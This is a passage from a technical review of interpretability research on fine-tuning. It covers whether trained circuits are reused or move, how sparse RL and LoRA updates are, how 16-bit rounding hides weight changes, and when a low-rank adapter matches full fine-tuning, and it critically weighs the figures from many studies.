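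They also tested models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. After this fine-tuning, one model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, no more than a model pretrained on stories without twists. After 30 steps of training both to write twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the other model in 31%.

In both studies, fine-tuning reused what the model could already do, but the results lead to different predictions about which weights must change. In entity tracking, the outputs of the old heads improved, which at least suggests training those heads. In the counting models, the old ability stayed nearly the same, and the change was often in the later half of the network. An engineer who trained only the counting mechanism would have excluded the part of the network that ordinary training changed. Evidence of reuse therefore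 doesn't automatically support locate-then-tune.

### Amplification in the indirect-object circuit

The best evidence for training the located heads comes from *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right continuation is "Rebecca". Earlier work had traced the circuit for this task in detail. Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output.

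Performance here is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. It rose from 3.55 in the original model to 26.83 after 100 epochs (passes over the training data). The circuit grew from 1.92% of the model after one epoch to 2.68% after 100, but the additions contributed less and less to performance. After three epochs, they contributed 2.2 of the circuit's 11.5 points. After 100, they contributed 0.4 of 26.7, and the original circuit supplied the rest.

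Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification. In GPT-2 small, it strengthened both the helpful heads and the heads that lower the score of the right name. At least one head also changed function. It had been a backup that takes over when the name movers fail, but it became a name mover itself, and its contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

They also trained the model on wrong answers, so that the sentence above ended with "Mark". After five epochs, the score difference was −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the heads that had held back "Rebecca" now held back "Mark". Training had reversed the behaviour largely by changing the heads that already produced it, and retraining on the correct sentences restored their original roles. The results were similar for a task in which the model completes a date with a later year. For these tasks, an analyst who studied the original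 model would have predicted most of the important heads.

However, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small could already do the task with about 98% accuracy before any fine-tuning. In their own experiments, on mathematics that the models did badly, connections changed faster than components. The new components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Their rate of change adds up the differences between successive checkpoints, so a connection that drops out and later returns counts twice, and the total overstates how different the final circuit is from the first.

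### Following circuits through training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) challenged static localization most directly in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks from 15 datasets and extracted circuits at up to 200 points in each run. Most runs trained on a target task and, at the same time, on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions that represented abilities the model should keep. Each component in their circuits is a single matrix, and each attention head has its own query, key, value and output matrices.

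They followed each circuit with two measures. Let I(e) be the size of the change in the model's output when the experimenter patches the connection e. Circuit distance adds up how much these effects differ between the original weights θ and the trained weights θ′:

circuit distance = Σ |I(e) before − I(e) after|, summed over all connections e

They then scale the total so that tasks with large and small outputs are comparable. Circuit stability measures how consistent a circuit is across data samples at one moment. To compute it, they draw two random samples of the task's data, rank all the connections by their effects on each sample, and correlate the two rankings. A value near 1 means both samples give nearly the same circuit.

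The table shows circuit distances for Mistral-7B in the paper's units. The last three tasks use only 500 examples that the model already answered correctly.

| Target task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (repeating an earlier pattern) | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| SST-2 (sentiment), already correct | 1.05 | 0.74 |
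| Winogrande (resolving references), already correct | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Gender (choosing a pronoun), already correct | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Attention connections changed more than MLP connections on every task except Gender. Circuits also change when the model trains on only one task. In a separate experiment that did not use OpenBookQA, the attention distance for induction was 1.43 when the model trained on induction alone, 1.45 with one other task and 1.85 with ten. Increasing the training data from 500 examples to 100,000 barely changed the distance but made the circuits more stable.

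Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits change freely during training, even for skills the model has already mastered, so a circuit found before training is out of date afterward. Some of the change on mastered tasks may be damage, because accuracy on them fell 3 to 7 points from 100%.

Circuit distance also can't distinguish movement from amplification. Suppose a circuit has two connections with effects of 4 and 1. If training doubles both, to 8 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. If training swaps them, to 1 and 4, the distance is 3 + 3 = 6. The two distances are close even though doubling is pure reuse and swapping is pure movement. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small would have had a very large distance after 100 epochs, even though the original heads still performed nearly all of the task. A large circuit distance is therefore compatible with what Chhabra and colleagues found.

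Attention could also have a higher total than MLP simply because it has more connections, since the measure is a sum and the paper describes no correction for their number. By this count, Mistral-7B has about 4,000 attention components and only 64 MLP matrices. Comparing the same kind of component across tasks avoids this problem. Both attention and MLP connections changed less on the two sets of facts than on induction and list reversal.

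Rankings are better evidence of movement, because doubling every effect leaves a ranking unchanged. In their later paper on forecasting circuits, Chen and colleagues ranked Mistral-7B's components on the indirect-object task before and after full fine-tuning. Only 10 of the top 50 were the same, although GPT-2 small had kept its circuit on this task. Some of the difference may come from ranking matrices instead of heads, since a head can stay important while its value matrix replaces its query matrix in the top 50. Some of it is probably sampling error. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, two samples of the induction data gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.63 before any training. The most important components do seem to change in larger models, but these figures make the change look bigger than it is.

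### Located components against random ones

Even if fine-tuning moves some of a mechanism, locating it can still be useful if training the located components works better than training others. Chen and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B. They trained the whole model, only 800 components from the original model's circuit, or only 800 random components with the same division between attention and MLP. Each set of 800 is about a fifth of the model's components. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* had lacked the random control.

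On arithmetic, training only the located components beat full training, both in accuracy and in a count of conflicts between the two tasks' circuits, but it had no substantial advantage over training random components. With budgets of 500 to 4,000 components, arithmetic accuracy was between 71% and 76% for located components and between 72% and 75% for random ones. The researchers suggest that training fewer components makes optimization easier, and that the original model's circuit leaves out many components that the trained model will need.

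The circuit also generally changed more, as measured by circuit distance, when Chen and colleagues trained only 800 components and froze the rest than when they trained everything. This was true whether they had located the 800 components or picked them at random. Freezing some weights can have this effect because the others may have to move further. In the two-weight model, w1 had to move from 2 to 3.12 when both weights were free, but to 4 when w2 was frozen.

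The arithmetic experiment provides limited evidence about learning. Chen and colleagues write that accuracy never rose above its level before training, which they attribute to competition with the second task. Elsewhere, they list arithmetic among the tasks with a starting accuracy below 40% and report a gain of 33 points from full training, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. If accuracy did not rise, the experiment compares how well each restriction limits the loss of accuracy, not how well each set of components learns arithmetic.

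Located components outperformed random ones in two cases. In one, with budgets of 3,000 to 3,500 components, they led by one or two points. A located set of that size includes nearly 80% of all components, so a random set of the same size must contain most of the same ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training this many components is close to training the whole model.

In the other, more informative case, they fine-tuned the whole model, extracted the circuit from the fine-tuned model, returned to the original weights, and trained only the components in that circuit. On arithmetic, this did clearly better on both the target task and OpenBookQA. Location can therefore matter, even on a task where static localization was no better than chance. But like CircuitLoRA, this method needs a completed training run before anyone can choose where to train.

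### Forgetting facts and forgetting skills

Studies of unlearning, which trains a model to lose some knowledge or ability, often report that located components do much better than random ones. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning usually targets facts, which they associate with MLP layers. They had found that MLP circuits change little, so a circuit found before training would still be roughly right afterwards. Skills such as induction depend more on attention, so their circuits would go out of date.

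They tested this by making Mistral-7B unlearn WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, and separately unlearn induction. In the table, "forgotten" is one minus the accuracy on the task being unlearned, and "kept" is the accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Components trained | Biology: forgotten | Biology: kept | Induction: forgotten | Induction: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
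| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The located components led the random ones by 2.0 points on biology and 0.3 on induction, the order Chen and colleagues predicted, but the gaps are too small to support the explanation. On induction, the random components had already removed over 95% of the skill, so a better choice could remove little more. The biology questions have four options, so a model guessing without the knowledge would score 0.75, and both sets of components came within four points of that.

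Random variation could also account for a gap of two points. Chen and colleagues say that results varied little across five random seeds, but they report only one representative run and don't say how large the variation was. Scores could change a lot within a run. When Chen and colleagues repeated the induction experiment without the second task, the score for the random components went from 0.33 to 0.81, 0.67 and then 0.92 over the last four epochs, ending above the located components' score of 0.89.

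The comparison covers only one body of knowledge and one skill, which differ in many other ways, so it would be weak even if the gaps were larger. The explanation also fits poorly with work on knowledge editing, which Chen and colleagues cite as another area where localization seems to succeed because facts are in the MLP layers. Hase and colleagues studied such facts and found that causal tracing was almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. Guo and colleagues did get more robust unlearning by targeting the MLP layers that look up facts, but not by targeting components chosen by their effect on the output. The smaller circuit distances for FEVER and zsRE support a difference between facts and skills better than the unlearning scores do.

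### Why a later experiment favoured static choice

Three months later, several of the same researchers published the ablation of their forecasting method. In that ablation, static localization did beat random selection on arithmetic. Both papers used Mistral-7B and the same learning rate, but the experiments differed in most other ways.

| | *Navigating by Old Maps* | Later ablation |
|---|---|---|
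| Free to train | 800 whole matrices, about 20% of components | 20% of individual weights, or LoRA with unequal ranks |
| Second task in training | OpenBookQA | None |
| Epochs | 10 | 3 |
| Form of the answer | A number | One of seven letters |
| Static against random | No clear difference | 55.8% against 43.8% for weights, 83.5% against 76.4% for LoRA |

The budgets may differ in size despite looking alike, because a fifth of the components need not contain a fifth of the weights. One MLP matrix in Mistral-7B has over a hundred times as many weights as one head's query matrix, so the number of weights in the earlier budget depends on how many MLP matrices it included. This can't explain why static choice failed to beat random choice under that budget, because the random set had the same mix of component types.

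The finer selection possible with individual weights than with whole matrices may have helped. It is not the whole explanation, because static choice also won in the LoRA version, which ranks whole matrices. Ranking mistakes do less harm in that version, though, because even the lowest-ranked matrix gets an adapter, so a mistake reduces a component's capacity without freezing it.

The second task and the length of training seem more important. In the earlier experiment, the model had to learn arithmetic while preserving its answers to science questions, and accuracy ended up in the same narrow range whichever components were free to change. The later ablation had no second task, and its scores for individual weights ranged from 16% to 99%, so the choice of weights could matter far more. Training for three epochs instead of ten also favours sets of weights that learn quickly, because slower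 sets have less time to catch up. The multiple-choice format may have helped too, because the original model probably has mechanisms for reading options and answering with a letter, and static localization can find existing mechanisms.

If this is right, static localization can speed up learning on some tasks without raising the model's final accuracy. Nobody has tested this by changing one of these conditions at a time. The advantage was also specific to arithmetic, since Chen and colleagues found no real lead for static localization on logic in either version.

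### New directions in the middle layers

These studies all test whether the same components or connections matter after training. But a component can stay important and still do something new, such as write to residual stream directions it did not use before. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) looked for such changes in models they had trained with LoRA to tell word senses apart, such as the money and river senses of "bank". They tested whether the adapters reshape directions that already separate the senses or create new ones.

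Wang and colleagues found new directions, concentrated in the middle layers and at the tokens that matter most for the task. The adapted models did better on text like their training data but transferred poorly to other kinds. The researchers attribute both results to the new directions, which extend the model's representation in a way that suits the training data.

A circuit drawn at the level of heads and layers could look the same before and after such training, so this result is compatible with the reuse that Prakash and colleagues observed in entity tracking. But finding the right layer may not be enough to predict the update, because training may add a direction there that doesn't exist in the original model. Wang and colleagues used their findings to design an adapter that puts more capacity in the middle layers, encourages more varied ranks and adjusts the answer tokens slightly.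 It improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar text without a larger training budget. Because the adapter makes all three changes together, we can't tell from the overall improvement how much came from choosing the right layers.

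## Are weight changes concentrated or spread out?

If ordinary training changes only a small part of a model, it should be safe to freeze the rest. Some studies find that training leaves most weights unchanged, while others find changes nearly everywhere. The findings differ partly because an update can be concentrated by one measure and spread out by another.

### Four measures

Researchers describe the update ΔW to a weight matrix W in four main ways:

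- **Share of weights changed.** This is the fraction of entries in ΔW that are not zero. Papers often report the fraction that stayed the same instead, and call it update sparsity.
- **Size.** The norm ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The sum itself, often called the energy, adds up across matrices, so each layer has a share of the total.
- **Rank.** This is the number of independent directions in ΔW.
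- **Share of the effect.** This is how much of the change in behaviour remains when the experimenter applies only one part of the update, or patches only some of the activations.

A small invented example shows how much these can differ. Two 4 × 4 matrices, P and Q, take the same input vector and add their outputs to the residual stream. Training adds 0.0001 to the four weights on P's diagonal and to all 16 weights of Q. On the prompts of interest, the input vector is (1, −1, 1, −1).

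| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its weights changed | 25% | 100% |
| Share of the total energy | 20% | 80% |
| Rank of the update | 4 | 1 |
| Share of the effect on these prompts | 100% | 0% |

P changes few weights but uses every available direction, while Q changes every weight along a single direction. Q has most of the energy but no effect on these prompts, because the input's positive and negative entries cancel.

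### Sparse updates after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that training changes few weights. The researchers compared ten released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning (RL), and counted a weight as unchanged if its value differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models they checked. They use "RL" broadly, to include methods such as DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

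The changed weights were spread across the model, with a similar share in nearly all matrices apart from the normalization layers, which hardly changed. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank, the updates averaged at least 99% of the maximum possible rank. RL updates therefore look like P in the example.

They then repeated the training from the same starting weights, but froze every weight that had not changed in the first run, which was most of the model. Neither training method scored lower with these weights frozen. With DPO, the average score on five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% when all weights could change. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% when all weights could change.

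Mukherjee and colleagues also conclude that the two runs produce almost the same model, because 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the frozen weights agree by construction and all the disagreement is among the trained ones. If the trained weights made up about 20% of the model, as in the researchers' analysis of a PRIME run, nearly half of them differed by more than 10⁻⁵ between the two PRIME runs. All the weights agreed to within 10⁻⁴, but that is a loose tolerance. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, Adam would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far.

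The experiment also didn't compare the subnetwork with a randomly placed one. A random subnetwork might have worked too, since a random mask did nearly as well as one chosen from the pretrained weights in the RLVR mask test by Zhu and colleagues. Finding the experiment's subnetwork also takes a complete training run.

A control experiment suggests that the sparsity isn't specific to RL. Mukherjee and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a model on its own correct answers, and 91.2% of the weights stayed unchanged. In a released model trained in a similar way over repeated rounds, 69.4% were unchanged. DPO on text unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged. Sparsity seems to depend on how close the training text is to what the model would already write, since learning such text requires only small corrections. However, the comparison includes models that different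 groups trained with different settings, so the learning rate may explain part of the gap.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the limit set by the KL anchor holds even without an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model. The control experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues fits this claim reasonably well. When they removed such a penalty, sparsity barely changed, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

### What 16-bit storage hides

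Most released models store their weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format in which adjacent numbers differ by about 0.4% to 0.8%. Near 0.04, adjacent numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so a change of less than 0.00012 to a weight of 0.04 rounds back to the old value. For a weight of 0.001, this threshold is 32 times smaller.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ doesn't account for the gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although it has moved 128 steps on the BF16 scale. They instead count a weight as unchanged only if the difference is at most 0.1% of the larger value. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are further apart than that, so in practice the test checks whether the stored bits are identical.

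By this test, RLVR left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. In one comparison, researchers trained two copies of a 14-billion-weight model to similar mathematical ability, one with each method. RLVR left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, compared with 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The methods therefore do differ, but the fixed tolerance exaggerates how sparse RLVR's changes are. *Sparsity Curse* still uses that tolerance, and two of its models also appear in the study by Zhu and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of unchanged weights.

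| Model | Fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ | Test suited to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 77.4 | 53.8 |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | 70.3 | 45.5 |

Even the corrected figures count only changes that appear in the stored weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite another group's finding that it mostly disappears when the model is in 32-bit precision. RLVR seems to push on most of the weights, but many of these pushes are too small for BF16 to record. Mukherjee and colleagues had inferred from saved checkpoints that about 72% of the weights in a PRIME run never received an update, but such checkpoints would not show updates that small.

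Rounding also complicates the finding about rank. Suppose Q's diagonal weights are 0.001 and its other weights are 0.04. Training adds 0.0001 to all of them, which is a rank-one update. In BF16, rounding erases the change to all but the diagonal weights, so the stored update has four non-zero entries and rank four, like P's. A sparse, full-rank difference between two BF16 models could therefore come from a dense, low-rank update. Rank also counts every independent direction, however small, so it doesn't measure how many the improvement needs.

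### Do separate runs change the same weights?

The locations of the changes are more consistent than their number. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair they computed the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = positions changed in both runs / positions changed in at least one

In the layer reported in detail, the average overlap was about 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. If two runs each changed a random 60% of the weights, they would have 36% of all positions in common and cover 84% between them, for an overlap of 0.43. At the same 60%, an overlap of 0.58 would mean that the runs have about 44% of positions in common.

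Some of this agreement may come from how the weights are stored. All five runs start from the same weights, so small changes to the same large weights go unrecorded every time. The chance level of 0.43 does not account for this, and a fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights registered changes more often than chance would predict. Their rotation experiment doesn't rule out the storage explanation, since rotating a matrix also changes which of its weights are small.

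Some evidence suggests that the changes follow a pattern beyond weight size. The changes formed bands along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the attention output matrix. In a separate run, the same peaks appeared early and grew as training went on. An analyst could probably use one RLVR run to guess where the next would make visible changes, though with many errors.

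Two updates can change the same weights in unrelated directions. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights but have a cosine similarity of 0. *Sparsity Curse* reports similarities close to 0 in nearly every layer for two pairs of RLVR models, each pair trained from one starting model. One interpretation is that each run learns a different shortcut, so sparsity is not evidence that the runs share a mechanism.

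Merging experiments give some support to this view. One pair of models with 7 billion weights scored 87.3% and 90.8% on GSM8K. Averaging their weights gave a model that scored 82.4%, below the 86.0% of the model they both started from. A pair of supervised models that scored 86.8% and 86.2% merged into one that scored 94.2%.

In the RLVR pair, 11.5% of all weights had changed in both models, and 5.6% had moved in opposite directions. That is close to half of the shared changes, as one would expect from unrelated updates. But separate RLVR runs can also change weights in mostly the same direction. In the same study, 18.5% of weights had changed in both a mathematics model and a coding model, and only 1.9% had moved in opposite directions, so about nine in ten of the shared changes agreed. Merging these two models still cut the coding score on HumanEval to 15.2%, from 36.6% for the coding model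 and 32.9% for the mathematics model, so opposing changes can't be the whole reason that merging fails.

### A tutor that changed at the output

The training data can affect where an update's energy goes. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3 32B to plan lessons. For each imaginary learner, the model designed five activities and made the same five kinds of choice for each activity, such as how much support to give. The scoring rule rated every choice separately, so repeating the best options in all five activities earned the highest score. The training examples followed this pattern, and their descriptions came from a bank of 100 stock phrases.

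Between 75% and 93% of the update's energy was in the output projection, the model's last matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The change per weight was 18 to 30 times as large there as in any of the 64 layers, which shared the rest of the energy almost evenly. The model had learned to repeat itself, selecting the same options in all five activities every time and copying 748 of 750 descriptions word for word from the bank.

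Four other adapters were trained on more varied examples, which corrected one kind of choice and left the model's other choices unchanged. The output projection had 66% to 80% of the energy in three of these adapters and 41% in the fourth. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model fixed phrases and choices by changing its output stage, but has to change more of its internal computation when the right answer varies.

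That is plausible, though they trained each adapter only once and did not fix the random seed, so some of the differences may be noise. They also infer the output projection's role from the size of its update, without checking whether the tutor would behave the same with only that part of the update, or with only the rest. The result depends, too, on their choice to put an adapter in the output projection.

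### When the number format decides

When an update is very small, the format in which the weights are stored can determine which modules change at all. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) adapted Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-weight NVIDIA model, to make fewer mistakes in long programming tasks. NVIDIA publishes the model in BF16 and in a compressed version that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. The researchers merged the adapter from their BF16 model into both versions to see how much of the update would remain.

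| Modules | Norm kept in BF16 | Norm kept in the compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 12% (8-bit) |
| Mamba input projections | 32% | 8% (8-bit) |
| Shared experts | 37% | 0% (4-bit) |
| All adapted modules | 34% | 7% |

Mamba layers do a similar job to attention by a different method, and the shared experts are MLP blocks that process every token. None of the stored values in the 4-bit experts changed. For their own compressed release, the researchers therefore left the experts frozen and adapted some BF16 matrices instead. The experts had 43% of the stored change's energy in the BF16 release and none in the compressed one. This difference in location is unrelated to how the model writes code.

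Before rounding, LoRA had changed practically all of the adapted weights. Even in BF16, though, the median change was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, so only about 2.6% of the weights still differed after rounding. These were the weights whose updates were large relative to the gap, whether or not they mattered to the task. As a result, the stored update pointed in quite a different direction from the trained one, with a cosine similarity of 0.26.

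Sandha and colleagues dealt with this by rounding the merged weights at every training step and computing the loss on the rounded model, so that training could account for what rounding would remove. They compared the result with ordinary LoRA, using the same data, objective and number of steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the base model scored 63.3% in their own tests.

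| | Ordinary LoRA, merged | Trained on rounded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the update kept | 34% | 34% |
| Stored change relative to the weights | 0.0031% | 0.0031% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.5 | 69.1 |

The two stored updates were the same size and changed about the same share of weights, but only one improved the model. An auditor could not have identified that one by measuring the size or sparsity of the changes.

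### Large changes and important ones

The same problem arises when analysts compare layers within one model. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set had a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained for reasoning. They measured how similar the activations were between each pair of points in a model, then reduced the result to one coordinate per layer. Brain researchers call this coordinate a gradient, but it is unrelated to the gradients used in training. A layer's displacement is how far its coordinate moves between the base model and a trained version.

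In the reasoning models, displacement peaked in a span of neighbouring layers covering 15% to 35% of the model, but the weight changes were spread across the layers with no matching peak. Over twelve comparisons, the median rank correlation between a layer's displacement and its relative weight change was close to zero (−0.014).

Lee and colleagues tested which measure was the better guide to behaviour by copying the weights of a span from each reasoning model into its instruction-tuned counterpart, without further training. Copying the high-displacement span raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Copying an equally wide span around the peak in weight change gave lower accuracy than copying the high-displacement span in all 18 combinations of model and problem set. Copying spans that did not overlap the high-displacement one made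 the models worse on average.

The method is a limited way to find where reasoning improved. Copying a span overwrites the sibling's instruction tuning, so a span may do badly because of what it replaces. The choice of span also depended on the problems used to measure displacement. Spans chosen with problems from the AIME 2025 competition beat random spans on those same problems in only one of the six models. But the weight-change peaks, where an analyst would naturally look first, were also a poor guide.

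A small experiment posted on an online forum found a similar mismatch with activation patching. It used Qwen2.5 7B with an adapter trained to give bad medical advice. The experimenter divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons, then searched for a small set that would make the advice safe again if their activations were replaced with the original model's. The final set was 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. On 36 new questions, a language model judged 27 of the patched model's answers safe, compared with 3 of the unpatched model's and 30 of the original's.

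The parts that the adapter changed most did not have the largest effects, and the rank correlation between size of change and size of effect was −0.167. According to the post, the adapter was attached to the MLP down matrices. If so, the 17 heads had the same weights in both models, and their outputs differed only because earlier MLP blocks had changed their inputs. However, the search also ranked the heads by how much the adapter had changed them, which makes sense only if the adapter changed some attention weights too.

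The experiment used one random seed, and the patch also raised the model's margin on unrelated science questions, so part of the improvement may not be specific to medical advice. Still, we would expect this result if training changed an early part of a path and patching interrupted it later. The 17 heads would be a good place to monitor or block the bad advice, but they may not contain the weights that training changed to produce it.

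## When is a low-rank update enough?

If a LoRA adapter of rank r matches full fine-tuning on a task, r directions per weight matrix were enough for that task. Engineers would like to know what rank will be enough before they train. They might be able to predict it from the skill's mechanism, but also from the amount of training data, the kind of training or the choice of matrices.

### The gap in code and mathematics

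Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 that LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on GPT-3, but they tested it on tasks that are fairly easy for current models. Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared the two methods on harder tasks in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics, using either continued pretraining or instruction training. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and instruction training used 73 million tokens of programming exercises or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems. They put adapters in every attention and MLP matrix and searched for a good learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table gives the best scores, in per cent, on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

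| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code, instructions | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4 | 64.2 |

Rank 256 is high for an adapter. On the programming exercises, the more common ranks of 16 and 64 reached only 35.8% and 41.7% after four epochs. On the mathematics problems, rank 64 was nearly enough, reaching 62.4%.

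The adapters also did less damage to other skills. After 20 billion tokens of code, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 61.7% with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. Part of this advantage arose because LoRA learned less, but on the programming exercises, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. When trained on mathematics, models forgot similar amounts with both methods.

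Biderman and colleagues then examined the full updates from continued pretraining on code. They found that accounting for 90% of an update's energy took 10 to 100 times as many singular directions as the rank of a typical adapter. The number rose with more data and was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices.

The high rank of full fine-tuning's updates may explain why LoRA fell behind, but Biderman and colleagues point out that a low-rank solution could exist even if full fine-tuning does not normally find it. They also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of singular values, so a high-rank update doesn't show that the skill itself is complicated.

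### Capacity and the learning rate

Thinking Machines investigated when the two methods perform equally well. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over an instruction dataset and part of a reasoning dataset, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. It compared losses instead of benchmark scores.

High-rank adapters followed almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first and then improved more slowly, with the slowdown starting sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to the data containing more information than the adapter's parameters can hold. Most instruction-training datasets are small enough to avoid this.

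The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns that people often keep the old rate when they switch to LoRA, which puts the adapter at a disadvantage whatever its rank. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some experiments, and raising the rank did not help.

A controlled comparison on a different task supports the point about learning rates. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 random seeds per condition. At learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning beat rank-16 LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. On the encoder, a model that reads the prompt in both directions, the gap closed when they tuned the learning rate for both methods in the same way. Training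 the adapter to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict also closed the gap by raising accuracy 4.0 points. Training it to add a sentence of the same length with no content did not help.

Capacity explains some but not all of Biderman and colleagues' results. Thinking Machines cites evidence that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorizing a text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter in every matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters, so it could store about 1.3 billion bits, far fewer than the 20 billion or so that the code dataset could require. By the same arithmetic, a rank-64 adapter could store 320 million bits, over four times what the 73 million tokens of programming exercises require. Yet it scored 8 points below full fine-tuning's best result. The 2-bit figure describes what a network can hold after very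 long training, so it may be a poor guide to a run of a few epochs. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it cannot yet accurately predict when LoRA will match full fine-tuning.

### How much reinforcement learning has to store

Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on math problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH set, and rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on a larger and harder collection, Qwen3 8B improved at almost the same pace with adapters of various ranks as with full fine-tuning, and its reasoning grew longer in the same way.

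Thinking Machines had expected this from an estimate of how much information the training provides. In the MATH experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, and each answer earned a single reward. At one bit per answer, the total is

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter in every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, over nine times as many. At the same rate of one bit per answer, the 5.3 million answers used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provide 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training too.

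The estimate assumes a policy-gradient method, in which the reward only scales an update that the model's answer determines. It also assumes one pass-or-fail reward per answer. Such a reward provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, each answer provides about 0.47 bits, and if it never solves the problem, each answer provides none. The 320,000 bits are therefore an upper limit. A method that also trained the model to predict its surroundings could provide much more information per answer.

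A low-rank adapter may be unable to express the necessary change even if that change takes few bits to describe. Adding 0.1 to every weight on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be specified in one short sentence, but the update has rank 4,096. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bit estimate, and not all of them show LoRA matching full fine-tuning. In the RLVR comparison by Yin, Wu and colleagues, PiSSA collapsed and ordinary LoRA finished 2.4 points behind full fine-tuning.

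This forecast depends only on the number of answers, the form of the reward and the size of the adapter, not on how the model solves mathematics problems.

### Attention or MLP

The choice of matrices mattered more than the number of parameters. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with either rank-256 adapters in the attention matrices (0.25 billion parameters) or rank-128 adapters in the MLP matrices (0.24 billion). The attention adapters did clearly worse, and adding them to MLP adapters did not improve results. (The published counts match the shapes of the matrices only if both versions also had an adapter on the output projection.) MLP adapters also did better in a mixture-of-experts model, on a small reasoning dataset, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

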